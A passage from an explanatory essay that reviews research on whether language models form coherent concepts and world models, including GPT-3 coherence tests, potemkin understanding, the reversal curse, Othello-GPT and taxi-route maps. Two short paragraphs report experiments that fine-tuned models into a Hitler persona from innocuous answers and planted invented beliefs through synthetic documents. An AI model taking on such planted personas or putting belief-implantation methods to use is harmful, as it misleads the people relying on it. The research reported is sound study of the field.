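The human results agreed even though Belgian students listed the features in Dutch and Americans did the other two tasks in English. Suresh and colleagues suggest that people have a common conceptual "core" that changes little from task to task. GPT-3 computes its representation of each word from the surrounding text, so it may have no such core.

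A less drastic possibility is that GPT-3 was just bad at using a seven-point scale. In the table, its features and choices matched each other as well as people's choices and ratings did, so its incoherence was almost entirely in the ratings. The arrangement from its ratings also matched the human arrangements least well, accounting for only 14% to 51% of their variation, compared with 78% to 89% for the arrangement from its features. Each human volunteer rated all 435 pairs and could develop a sense of what deserved a 4, whereas GPT-3 received a separate prompt for each pair.

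The human figures also describe groups, combining features from a study of 1,003 people, choices from 18 and ratings from 10. Averaging removes individual quirks, and the researchers didn't check whether any one person's answers to all three tasks agreed. The results therefore show that people's pooled concepts are much the same across languages and tasks, but they are weaker evidence about any one person's concepts.

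The feature task comes close to a complete process of asking questions. When asked to list the features of 30 things, GPT-3 produced 580 different features but only 786 pairings of a thing with a feature. The researchers then asked whether each thing had each feature, which took 17,400 yes/no questions, many of them as odd as whether an alligator has wheels. GPT-3 answered "yes" to 7,845. The arrangement based on all these answers matched the human arrangements better than the one based on the lists alone. Systematic questions therefore drew out a good deal that GPT-3 had left out of its lists.

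Suresh and colleagues also had some models reason step by step before answering. This brought the models' arrangements closer to people's, but it made only some of them more coherent, and none came near the human level.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also examine a model's internal numbers instead of its answers. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this mainly with LLaMA3-70B, a Meta model that anyone can download and inspect. It had learned only to predict text, from more than 15 trillion words and word fragments.

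In the reverse-dictionary task, the model had to supply the word for a description, such as "moon" for "Earth's natural satellite". The prompt began with examples of other descriptions and their words. LLaMA3-70B named 79.5% correctly with one example and 89.5% with 24.

A model might do this by storing pairs of descriptions and words, so the researchers planted a false pair. They matched a description with an arbitrary label, such as a capital letter, and then asked the model about the same description. When this was the only example, the model repeated the label. As they added correct examples for other things, the model gave the proper word more often, although the false pair was still in the prompt. Its answer about one thing therefore depended on what the prompt showed about others, whereas a lookup table would have kept returning the stored label.

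For each set of examples, the researchers recorded the model's internal numbers for every description and calculated from them how similar each thing was to every other. The similarities after one example had a correlation of 0.80 with those after 120 examples, and this rose to 0.97 after 24 examples. So the model had nearly the same structure of similarities whichever examples it saw. The researchers also tested 66 other models. Those that named things well had structures much like one another's, while the weak ones each differed in their own way.

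Assigning things to categories by these similarities gave the right category 90.6% of the time. The internal numbers also predicted how people rate things on particular scales, such as how fast a cheetah is compared with other animals, and did so well for 48 of 52 combinations of a category and a feature.

The match was weaker for the odd-one-out choices that Zheng and colleagues had used. LLaMA3-70B's similarities predicted 52.4% of people's choices, against a ceiling of 67.7%. Zheng and colleagues' embedding had done better, but they had fitted it to human choices, while LLaMA3-70B was given none during the test.

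The researchers calculated LLaMA3-70B's choice of the odd one out from its internal numbers rather than asking it to choose. Changde Du and colleagues, also in 2025, asked models directly, including some that take in images as well as text. They collected 4.7 million choices and used them to fit embeddings with 66 dimensions, and people could interpret many of those dimensions. So a human-like structure can show up in a model's answers as well as in its internal numbers.

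Xu and colleagues accept that a model needn't use this structure when it produces ordinary text. A model could therefore have stable similarities between things and still answer "yes" when asked whether an egg's yolk surrounds its shell.

More recent evidence in Brown University's *Do AI language models 'understand' the real world?* (2026) suggests that language models can develop an internal mathematical distinction between commonplace, improbable, impossible and nonsensical events. Gu and colleagues' four rules cannot separate the improbable from the impossible, since an inside-out egg breaks none of them. But this evidence also does not show how much the distinction affects what a model says about eggs.

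### What text leaves out

LLaMA3-70B's predictions of people's choices were worst when people seemed to have relied on colour or texture. Brain scans showed a similar pattern. The model's internal numbers helped to predict brain activity in people looking at pictures, especially in areas that respond to categories such as faces and places. An embedding built from human choices was a better predictor in the areas that handle the early stages of vision. Xu and colleagues compare the gap between the model and people to the one between blind and sighted people, who also disagree most about colour.

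*Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) found a similar divide across 4,442 words. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 agreed closely with people on things like emotion, but less well on what the senses or the body contribute to a concept. GPT-4 agreed with people more closely than GPT-3.5 did, which the researchers link to its additional training on images. The benefit seemed to extend to touch, which images don't convey directly.

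Pictures alone don't produce human-like concepts either. In *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision*, Chen, Qi and colleagues (2025) found that an image-trained system matched 43.7% of people's odd-one-out choices. Training it to organize things more like human brain activity does raised this to 49.9%.

If a model has the relations between colours right, it may need little help to connect them to the colours themselves, just as the blind person who gained her sight needed only a tomato and a lemon. Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tried something similar with GPT-3, using 367 named colours and their RGB codes, which give the amounts of red, green and blue light in a colour as three numbers. The prompt gave the codes and names of some colours, mainly basic colours and shades of red, and GPT-3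 then had to name others, such as navy blue, from their codes.

GPT-3 could have memorised these codes, which are all over the web. So Patel and Pavlick also rotated the whole space of colours, which gave every name the wrong code but kept the colours in the same positions relative to one another. In a third version, they assigned the codes at random. They ran equivalent tests with compass directions and with words such as "left" and "top", using grids of zeros with a single 1 to mark a position.

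| What GPT-3 had to name | True positions | Rotated or swapped | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 23% | 21% | 11% |
| Compass directions | 30% | 29% | 8% |
| Words such as "left" and "top" | 28% | 27% | 13% |

GPT-3 did almost as well in the rotated version as with the true codes, even though memorised codes would have been useless there. Its score fell sharply only when the relations between the colours disappeared. In an interview published by Brown University (2024), Ellie Pavlick said this suggests "some kind of consistency to its internal representations for color". That seems right, but she also said the model performed well, which is too generous a description of a 21% score. The scoring was also lenient, since "red" counted as correct for "deep tuscan red".

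RGB codes are also symbols, so GPT-3 was connecting one set of symbols to another and hadn't achieved grounding. The experiment supports the more modest claim that a system can learn enough about how colours are related to extend a few given links to new colours. Smaller models of the same type mostly failed at this, so training on text doesn't always produce this ability.

Models that take in images can be incoherent in ways that checks on statements would miss. An egg's colour doesn't affect how fast it rolls, so changing only the colour shouldn't change judgements of its speed. In *Do Vision-Language Models Have Internal World Models?*, Gao, Pi and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on simulated scenes in which they could vary one property and hold the rest constant. Models tended to judge blue objects as faster than green ones.

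The newest models in that study, such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had caught up with people on some questions about a single view. They compared the sizes of objects correctly 92% to 100% of the time, and people did so 93% of the time. Working out positions from several views of a scene tests integration, because no single view contains the answer. None of these models scored above 70% on that task, while people scored over 90%.

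Predicting what happens next was harder still. Gao and colleagues examined four of the older models, counting only the cases where the model had perceived the starting scene correctly, and prediction accuracy rose by about four percentage points at most. Most of the mistakes therefore came from the prediction and not from misreading the picture.

### Definitions without use

Examiners don't ask students every possible question, and Mancoridis and colleagues explain why a few can be enough. They treat a way of understanding a concept as a function f that marks every relevant statement or example as valid or invalid, with f* as the correct one. A "keystone" is a smallest set of questions S such that, for every way f that a human being might understand the concept,

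if f agrees with f* on every question in S, then f = f*.

A few questions can show how a person understands an object because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will make the same mistake in every haiku. If a child tells you that an egg's white is inside the shell and the yolk is inside the white, you don't need to ask whether the yolk surrounds the shell. GPT-3 showed that a language model's answers might not fit together this way, so you had to ask it the further question too.

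Like Moore's experimenter with the sealed box, an examiner has to know something in advance about the possibilities. We know from long experience how people tend to misunderstand things. A language model may misunderstand them in quite different ways, so an exam that is conclusive for a student may prove little about the model. When a model passes such an exam without understanding the subject, Mancoridis and colleagues call it "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages that supposedly impressed Catherine the Great.

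"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still misclassified about 28% of examples, compared with 50% for random guessing, and failed about 40% of the time when they had to produce or edit an example. For instance, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme clearly, but completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, then correctly said that it didn't rhyme.

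The argument assumes that people who can define a concept can also use it, which is doubtful if they have learnt the definition by rote. Mancoridis and colleagues point to failures that no person who understood the concept would make, but they didn't give the whole test to a group of people, so we can't tell how much of the 40% is specific to machines. They did find that adding correctly classified examples to the definition made it only a slightly better keystone for the models.

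The paper also reports an automatic test that used questions from a standard exam. After answering one correctly, a model wrote related questions, answered them and marked its own answers. It also wrote answers that were meant to be slightly wrong, and marked those too. The mark differed from the expected one about 31% of the time overall, and about 33% of the time for o3-mini, which had contradicted itself in only 1.5% of cases when it judged its own examples. This test is harder than the earlier one, and it also counts some failures that have little to do with coherence, such as when a model tries to write a wrong answer, accidentally writes a right one and then marks it as right.

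### Why the studies disagree

The most obvious difference between the studies is the age of the models. GPT-3 in 2022 could hardly identify which part of an egg surrounds which, and LLaMA3-70B was trained on much more text. Xu and colleagues' comparison of 67 models suggests that better models have more stable and more similar structures. But age can't fully explain the different results. GPT-4o contradicted itself more often than several models of about the same generation, and o3-mini looked very coherent or rather incoherent depending on the test.

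It also matters whether researchers question a model or examine its internal numbers. A question tests the structure together with everything else the model needs to produce an answer, such as the ability to use a seven-point scale. Examining the internal numbers avoids that problem, but they may describe a structure that doesn't affect the answers. They also don't necessarily look more coherent. Suresh and colleagues examined GPT-3's internal numbers too, and found that they accounted for only 66% of the variation in the arrangement from its features.

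The largest disagreement is about what coherence requires. Gu and colleagues looked for logical conflicts between statements about the parts of one thing. Suresh and colleagues checked whether different tasks produced the same similarities between things. Xu and colleagues changed the examples in the prompt but kept the task the same. That test is much easier to pass, so their correlation of 0.97 doesn't contradict the low scores for GPT-3's ratings.

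A system could pass any one of these tests and fail another. It could judge an egg to be more like a tomato than a hammer in every task and context without knowing that the shell surrounds the yolk. A program with a correct diagram of an egg would satisfy all four of Gu and colleagues' rules even if it had no information about tomatoes. The questions about an egg's parts test more directly whether a model has a single conception of an egg. The most informative version of this test would also put the questions to people individually.

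## Do language models join separate facts into a model of the world?

A language model that answers consistently about an egg may have joined separate facts itself, or it may have read thousands of descriptions in which people had already joined them. A better test is to give the model facts, one at a time, about something that no text describes, then ask a question that no single fact answers.

### Working out a city from its distances

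Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, ran a test like this with cities. They gave the centres of Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos codes such as "City 50337". They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5, which had already been trained on ordinary text, by training it further on questions and answers about how far a coded city was from another city, or in which direction it lay. No example gave a coded city's real name.

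Someone with a globe could solve this puzzle. Each distance puts the unknown city on a circle around a known one. Two circles cross at no more than two points, and a third usually shows which is right. The researchers made the puzzle harder by using only known cities at least 2,000 km away, adding an error of up to 200 km to each distance, and rounding the result to the nearest hundred. Each coded city appeared in 5,045 examples, made up of 1,009 questions in five wordings each. The questions covered the distance and direction of 500 known cities and the other four coded cities, plus the city's distance from itself.

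The researchers then asked each fine-tuned model what the codes stood for. The prompt contained none of the examples, and the model had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Across ten versions of GPT-3.5, each trained with different codes and wordings, the models named the right city 56% of the time on average. They could also answer a question that depended on knowing the city. The researchers asked which of five foods was common there, with the four wrong options taken from neighbouring countries, and the models gave the right one an average probability of 57%, compared with 20% for guessing.

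A model might output "Paris" whenever anyone asks about a mysterious city, so the researchers also measured, as a baseline, how often the models gave each name when asked about any of the codes. A model that always output "Paris" would be right for one code in five, the same as its 20% baseline. For multiple-choice questions, the baseline was the original GPT-3.5. The fine-tuned models beat both baselines.

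They also put up to 200 of the examples into a prompt for the original GPT-3.5, again without letting it reason in writing. It did no better than the baselines. Since the original model couldn't combine the examples even when they were in its prompt, the fine-tuned models are unlikely to have memorised them and combined them only when asked. The fine-tuned models probably combined them during training.

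I think this result is closer to winning a game of Twenty Questions than to forming a concept of something new. GPT-3.5 had already learned about Paris, its country and its food, so the distances only had to identify the city. When the hidden city was Ankara, the models tended to answer "Istanbul", even when the training included distances to nearby Turkish cities. They could tell London from Paris but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city. Treutlein and colleagues therefore used only large, famous cities in the main experiment.

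Another of their tasks depends less on such a catalogue. They trained GPT-3.5 on the inputs and outputs of functions with meaningless names, and it could often write out the definition, even one as arbitrary as x + 883. A definition can be used to answer unlimited questions that were never asked, so the model had found something more compact than its examples. But it did poorly on more complicated functions, and it was only slightly better than the baseline at applying one learned function to the result of another.

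Treutlein and colleagues warn that the effect is unreliable. It varied a lot between training runs and with the wording of the questions, and they doubted that models of the time could connect the messier evidence in real documents. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, although the two may have differed in more than size.

### A pointer to something already known

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) repeated some of these tasks with Gemma 3, a Google model whose internal numbers anyone can inspect. They found that fine-tuning often did little more than add one fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to those internal numbers. Training a steering vector directly and adding it wherever the code name appeared could produce the same ability.

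They suggest that the model already has a representation of Tokyo, for example, which it uses for all sorts of questions about the city, and that training finds a vector that pushes the code name towards that representation. If so, training on the thousand answers about distance and direction linked the code name to an existing representation instead of creating a new one. The vectors don't simply swap one name for another, though. They looked quite unlike the difference between the model's numbers for the code name and its numbers for the real name, and they varied between training runs.

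This experiment also confirms that language models don't join facts reliably. Gemma 3 almost never inferred the city when Wang and colleagues fine-tuned every layer (stage of processing), but it sometimes did when they adjusted a single middle layer.

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues ran an experiment that was even closer to a notebook of answers. They fine-tuned a model on 90 questions and answers about an unnamed person, on subjects such as his favourite music. Each answer was harmless and fitted many people, but together they matched Adolf Hitler. The model began to answer as Hitler on other subjects too. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes another of their experiments, in which a model trained to give nineteenth-century names for birds started to behave as if it came from the nineteenth century.

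Both models went beyond the answers they had learned, but the bird names didn't require the model's conclusion, since a modern historian of ornithology would give the same names. The names fitted more than one explanation of their source, just as the same observations can fit both "green" and "grue", and the model's earlier training presumably influenced which explanation it learned.

### Mapping places that don't exist

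In *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can build a layout it has never come across. They invented 1,024 places on a square 100 km across and trained a small language model on sentences that gave the distance and compass bearing between two places. After training on 80% of the 523,776 possible pairs, the model gave distances for the remaining pairs with an average error of 0.11%. After training on 40%, the average error was 2.63%.

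A lookup table would have had no entry for the remaining pairs. A map needs only two coordinates for each place, or 2,048 numbers in all, to fix every distance and bearing, and the model seems to have learned something similar. A probe was trained on most of the places to read their coordinates from the model's internal numbers. On the places left out of its training, it was off by about 1.2 km on average. The same method was off by 39 km when applied to the model before it had learned about the places.

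So for distances and bearings, this model meets the standard of integration. Its knowledge carried over less well to finding routes. Xia and colleagues then trained it on the shortest road routes between places, leaving 200 places out of every route. When they asked for routes between these 200, the model never gave the exact shortest one. But its routes started about 5 km from the correct starting point and ended about 10 km from the correct destination, while a model that hadn't learned the distances and bearings first was about 50 km off at both ends.

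The model's knowledge of the roads was also fragile. The researchers took 10,000 routes it had got right and changed the road at one important step, as if the driver had taken a wrong turning. After the change, only 12% of the roads it chose next were ones the driver could take. The model had a good map of the places but only a partial one of the roads connecting them.

New facts can also fail to join a model's existing map. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained small models from scratch on seven kinds of geometrical question about 5,075 real cities, identified only by codes. In a model trained on all seven kinds, the internal numbers formed a recognisable map of the world, although the model was never given any coordinates. Park then added 100 imaginary cities in the Atlantic and fine-tuned the model on one kind of question about them.

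When the new questions were about angles, the model could also use the new cities in the other kinds of question, but when they were about distances, it learned to answer only distance questions about those cities. A few distances are enough to fix a city's position, so a lack of information doesn't explain the failure. Training on distance questions together with another kind even gave worse results than training on the other kind alone. A probe could read the old cities' positions from the model's internal numbers, but its errors for new cities were nearly ten times as large when the model had learned them partly from distances as when it had learned them without distances.

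A model that learned about the new cities from the beginning placed them as accurately as any others, so their position wasn't the problem either. Park's fine-tuned model therefore resembled an asker who has an accurate map of the world but keeps facts about Atlantis separate from it. Park doesn't know why distances have this effect, and the experiment used small models, so the result may not apply to large ones.

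Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Logical Capabilities of Large Language Models via Out-of-Context Representation Learning*, tested a task closer to working out the layout of an egg. They added invented words to two language models and trained only the numbers that represent those words. The training facts might be that the first item is smaller than the second and the second is smaller than the third. The test could then be whether the model infers that the first is smaller than the third, an inference that also holds for "above".

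When trained on only the facts needed to work out the answers, Llama 3 and Mistral each averaged 45% across the tests, which shows no clear ability to join the facts. This training made learning hard because its answers were sometimes all "yes" when the correct test answers were all "no". With more varied facts, including examples of one thing not being smaller than another, the averages rose to 65% for Llama 3 and 60% for Mistral.

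The models were better at comparing items further apart in the order. Linking the facts one by one would make those comparisons harder, since they need more links. But the result would make sense if training had placed the words along a rough scale where only close neighbours are easy to confuse. Such a scale is a kind of structure, but it is too imprecise to determine reliably whether an egg's membrane is inside its shell.

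### Facts that work in only one direction

In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported a much simpler failure to connect facts. They fine-tuned language models on invented statements such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". The models could often complete such statements when given the first half, but when asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, they almost never gave the right name. They assigned the correct name no higher probability than any other name from the training set. Berglund and colleagues called this the reversal curse.

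A printed phone book has the same limitation. It lists numbers by name, so it is little help if you have a number and want the name. Someone who stored facts about an egg this way might be able to say what the shell surrounds but not what surrounds the yolk. This is one of the clearest examples of stored answers among the results on language models.

GPT-4 also had trouble reversing facts about real people. It named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. People have some trouble with reversals too, such as reciting the alphabet backwards, but few would fail to reverse a fact they had just learned about a composer.

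The same models could easily reverse a statement in the prompt, so they had the necessary logic but didn't apply it to what they had learned in training. Treutlein and colleagues' models managed some reversals, such as working out a function's input from its output. The researchers think this was easier because the models already knew how to invert simple functions, whereas nothing they knew connected Uriah Hawthorne to his music.

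Later methods reduced the problem by changing the training data. In 2024, Olga Golovneva and colleagues trained models on text in both the usual order and in reverse, which greatly improved their answers to reversed questions. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues had a language model write out what follows from each training sentence. For example, given "trillips are taller than zax", it would add that zax are shorter than trillips. They also prompted it to combine each document with the others and list all the consequences it could find. Fine-tuning on the original facts and these additions improved the models' answers to questions that required inference.

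The method is like a student working through the implications of her notes before an exam. This is a sensible way to learn, but someone has to think of each implication in advance. The method integrates what the model knows only if training on many worked examples teaches the model to connect facts that nobody connected for it.

Lampinen and colleagues found that models usually drew inferences better from facts in a prompt than from facts learned by fine-tuning. This seems to contradict the experiment with the hidden cities because the tasks are different. Finding Paris requires combining hundreds of inaccurate measurements, which suits training because each example can move the model's estimate a little closer to the right location. Reversing a sentence takes a single step, which is easy when the sentence is in the prompt.

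### Changing one fact and not the rest

Facts change, and a change to one usually affects others. Some researchers try to update a language model by editing the internal numbers that seem responsible for a particular fact. If the edit works, the model gives the new answer even when the question is worded differently.

Roi Cohen and colleagues (2023) tested the "ripple effects" of such edits. If an edit adds the fact that Jack Depp is the son of Johnny Depp, the model should also be able to say that Jack is the brother of Lily-Rose Depp, Johnny's daughter. Across 5,000 edits, the usual methods often failed to produce consequences of this kind. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than any editing method the researchers tested.

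In an internal model of a family or an egg, changing one part would also change the answers that depend on it. If editing a fact leaves those answers unchanged, the edit has only added an entry to a list. But this failure may reflect the editing more than the language model. If a surgeon could alter one of a patient's memories, we wouldn't expect the patient's other beliefs to change immediately, and we wouldn't conclude that the patient had never had a coherent view of the world.

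A more natural way to change a belief is to supply a lot of evidence for the new one. In 2025, Stewart Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned models on many machine-generated documents written as if an invented fact were true. The models often used the fact in reasoning several steps removed from it and stuck to it when challenged, which edited models generally didn't. The method worked less well for claims that contradicted basic knowledge about the world. This is roughly what one would expect if beliefs are connected, because a false claim about physics conflicts with far more of them than a false claim about a film does.

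### A board nobody described

In work published in 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small version of GPT on lists of legal moves from randomly generated games of Othello, then looked for a model of the world inside it. In Othello, players place discs on a grid of 64 squares and turn over their opponent's discs by trapping them in a line. The system saw only the names of the squares and wasn't given the board or the rules.

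The system, called Othello-GPT, learned to choose legal moves almost every time. It hadn't simply memorised games, because another version was trained without the quarter of all possible games that begin with a particular opening move, and it still made very few mistakes on those games.

A probe could identify from the system's internal numbers whether each square was empty, black or white, with an error rate below 2%. The researchers then tested whether Othello-GPT used this information by altering its internal numbers as if one disc had changed colour. Its predictions changed to moves that would be legal on the altered board, even when no real game could produce that board. By the standard of integration, this is good evidence of a usable model, because the system had combined separate facts about the board, the moves of the game, into a position that it used to predict the next move.

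The first probe was complicated, so a sceptic could say that the probe, not the system, had worked out the board. Neel Nanda and colleagues answered this objection later in 2023 by finding that a very simple probe was enough if it looked for "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". This is a convenient way to represent the board because the system has to predict moves for each player in turn.

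A more serious doubt is about how Othello-GPT works out the position. In 2024, a group of independent researchers reported that it seemed to rely on many narrow rules, each for a particular move next to particular discs. A person, by contrast, learns one rule for trapping discs and applies it anywhere on the board. On this account, Othello-GPT has an accurate model of the position but only a collection of special cases in place of the game's general rules. Which matters more depends on whether we are asking about this board or about Othello in general. The narrow rules could work well on an ordinary board and be no help on a larger one.

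### Good directions and a bad map

In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested several models by examining their answers instead of looking inside them. They trained the models to predict the next turn in taxi rides through Manhattan, each given as a start, a destination and a series of turns. Some models learned from the shortest routes, some from roughly shortest ones and some from random wandering. About 99% of the time, the best of them chose a turn that the streets allowed.

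One of their tests applies the principle behind Angluin's L∗ to the streets:

1. Take two different routes that end at the same junction, on rides with the same destination.
2. Take a series of turns that the model would accept after the first route.
3. Check whether it would also accept them after the second.

If a model accepts certain onward turns after one route to a junction but rejects them after another route to the same junction, it is treating one junction as two. Another test checks for the opposite mistake, treating two junctions as one. The taxi models did badly on these tests. When the researchers drew the map that best fitted the models' turns, it contained streets that don't exist. Vafa told Harvard's *Does AI understand?* that turning right gave him one map of Manhattan and turning left gave him another, and that the system "didn't really have any kind of conception of Manhattan".

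In *World Modeling in Transformers* (September 2026), Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas examined the internals of the same models and reached a different conclusion about the one trained on random wandering. They could tell which junction the taxi was at from that model's internal numbers, with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of the junctions, and could recover most of the streets between junctions.

The model used this map when it chose a turn. In one experiment, the researchers selected rides in which the taxi was one move from its destination. They replaced the model's internal pattern for the taxi's current junction with the pattern for another junction, also one move from the destination but needing a different turn. The model chose the turn that was right for the new junction in 93% of 200 cases, but in only 8% when they used the pattern for a random junction.

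Beckmann and colleagues think the model has a good map but sometimes mistakes the taxi's position on it. The model has to fit patterns for more than 4,500 junctions into far fewer independent dimensions, so the patterns overlap, and the wrong one can be strongest if the signal for the taxi's real position is weak. The model then chooses a turn that is legal at some other junction. This happens mostly on long rides that are still far from their destination, which were very rare in training.

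Many of these errors are harmless, because junctions with the same legal turns tend to have similar patterns. If the model confuses two junctions where a taxi can go north or east, its next turn will be legal either way.

They also explain why the model failed the test with two routes. The model's internal numbers identified the junction the routes shared in all 146 pairs they examined, including the 94 that failed. The model failed because it had trouble with the long and unusual rides that the test produced, not because it represented one junction as two.

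The models that learned from efficient routes are another matter.

| Training rides | Junctions identified reliably from the model's internal numbers | Long rides with no illegal turn | Rides that reached their destination despite forced detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 12.7% | 71.7% | 0.0% |
| Roughly shortest routes | 17.1% | 74.7% | 0.2% |
| Random wandering | 99.6% | 91.5% | 63.1% |

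The first two models could identify the direction of their destination, which is part of what a driver needs, but Vafa's description still fits them well. The third had a usable but unreliable map. When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening its signal for the taxi's correct position, the share of long rides with no illegal turn rose to 97.3%, and success with detours rose to 71.9%. But the researchers had to supply the correct position, and the model still failed on more than a quarter of the detours.

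The remaining disagreement is over what we want from a map. Vafa judges a model by whether its answers are consistent, which is what a passenger cares about. Beckmann and colleagues ask why they are inconsistent, which matters to someone who wants to fix the model. A person who knows a city well but gets lost after several diversions has a different problem from someone who never learned the streets, even if both take the same wrong turning.

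Vafa and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Othello, where a model trained on random games did well on their tests and one trained on championship games did not. Experts make few pointless moves, just as good drivers make few pointless turns, so their choices don't show what else was possible. Someone learning about eggs might likewise benefit from asking a few questions that a cook would have no reason to ask.

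### Having a structure and using it

*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) found that models can also form a map from a prompt and then fail to use it. The researchers placed unrelated ordinary words on a grid, moved repeatedly from one square to a neighbouring one, and gave the models the long list of words this produced. As the list went on, the numbers that represent the words inside the models came to reflect the layout of the grid.

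The prompt then gave examples of a simple rule, such as pairing each word with the one two squares below it, and asked the model to apply the rule to another word. Four models that anyone can download reached only about 40% accuracy, even on a grid of 16 words. Some could follow the rule itself, since they scored above 75% on the same grid when the prompt listed each word's coordinates. Lepori and colleagues call a representation "inert" if the model has it but doesn't use it to answer.

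They also tested some of the leading reasoning models, which sometimes succeeded but weren't reliable. Stronger models have appeared since, so this is weak evidence about the limits of current systems. Reasoning models may also get around the difficulty by writing out their reasoning, since a model that can describe the grid in words doesn't have to use an unwritten map of it. A person who sketches the layout of an egg before answering questions about it does the same, and we would usually say that person understands the egg.

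### Orbits without gravity

In 2025, Vafa and colleagues asked whether a model that predicts well has found the law behind what it predicts. Johannes Kepler discovered that planets move in ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force that also accounts for falling apples:

F = G m₁m₂ / r².

Here F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant.

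The researchers trained a model on the orbits of planets in many simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict the planets' future positions very accurately. They then fine-tuned it on a small set of examples to predict the force on each planet. If the model already represented something like gravity, those examples should have been enough. But its predictions were poor, and the formula the researchers found to fit them bore little resemblance to Newton's law. Different samples of solar systems gave different formulas.

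When o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were given a similar problem in a prompt, their predictions didn't follow Newton's law either. All three could have recited the law, but evidently that didn't guarantee they would use it when it applied.

The orbit model may have learned a collection of shortcuts instead of a model of the solar system, or it may have learned a model that represents where planets go but not what moves them. Kepler could predict orbits without a theory of gravity, and so could the orbit model. Kelvin's tide predictor contains nothing that represents gravity, and Craik still considered it a model of the tides. A model that left out what moves the planets would correctly predict their future positions, but it couldn't predict what would happen if the Sun lost half its mass.

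A 2026 reply from Ziming Liu and colleagues suggests that the result depended on how the system was built and trained. With a few general changes, such as treating positions as continuous quantities, a similar system learned to represent the ellipses. When they also limited it to the most recent positions, so that it couldn't fit a curve to a long stretch of orbit, its internal numbers came to represent forces. The same orbits can therefore lead to a model of the ellipses or a model of the forces, depending on the learner.

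### Must a capable agent have a model?

Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment, and that this model can be extracted from the agent's choices.

The method uses choices between two goals. Suppose a robot drops eggs onto a rug, and we want to find the probability it assigns to an egg breaking. We could ask it to make a long series of drops and aim either for at most half the eggs to break or for more than half to break. Its first action shows which outcome it has chosen, and a competent robot chooses the more likely one. We then repeat the question with different fractions. If the robot switches from "more than" to "at most" when the fraction reaches 70%, its choices imply that an egg has about a 70% chance of breaking.

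Doing this for every action in every situation gives a complete table of what leads to what. If P is the true probability of some result and P̂ is the estimate from the agent's choices, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Here n is the greatest number of steps in the goals the agent can handle, and δ measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible one, with δ = 0 for a perfect agent. If a perfect agent can handle goals of up to 101 steps and the true probability is 0.7, the estimate is within about 0.065 of it. With goals of up to two steps, the estimate is only guaranteed to be within about 0.65, which tells us almost nothing. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that cares only about the next step need not have learned a model.

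The proof depends on strong assumptions. The environment has a finite number of states, its rules never change, and the agent can see everything relevant about the current state. It must also be possible to get from any state to any other. A broken egg can't be mended, so the robot needs a supply of fresh ones, much as L∗ needs a fresh egg for each question. Most importantly, the agent has to do well at every goal of the permitted kinds, up to the maximum length. Nobody has shown that a language model meets this condition, and the taxi models clearly didn't, since they failed when forced to take detours.

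The theorem rules out an agent that achieves every goal while its choices reveal nothing about how the world works. Richens and colleagues conclude that a generally capable agent cannot be built without a world model, but saying that the agent must "contain" one may suggest more than the proof establishes. An enormous table, like Block's conversation machine, could list the best action for every goal in every situation. An agent using this table would pass every test, and someone could extract a correct model of the world from the entries, but the agent would only be looking up each action.

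The theorem therefore gives some support to the view that enough answers determine a model, even when the answers are only choices of action. But as with L∗, the person asking the questions may be the one who joins the answers together.
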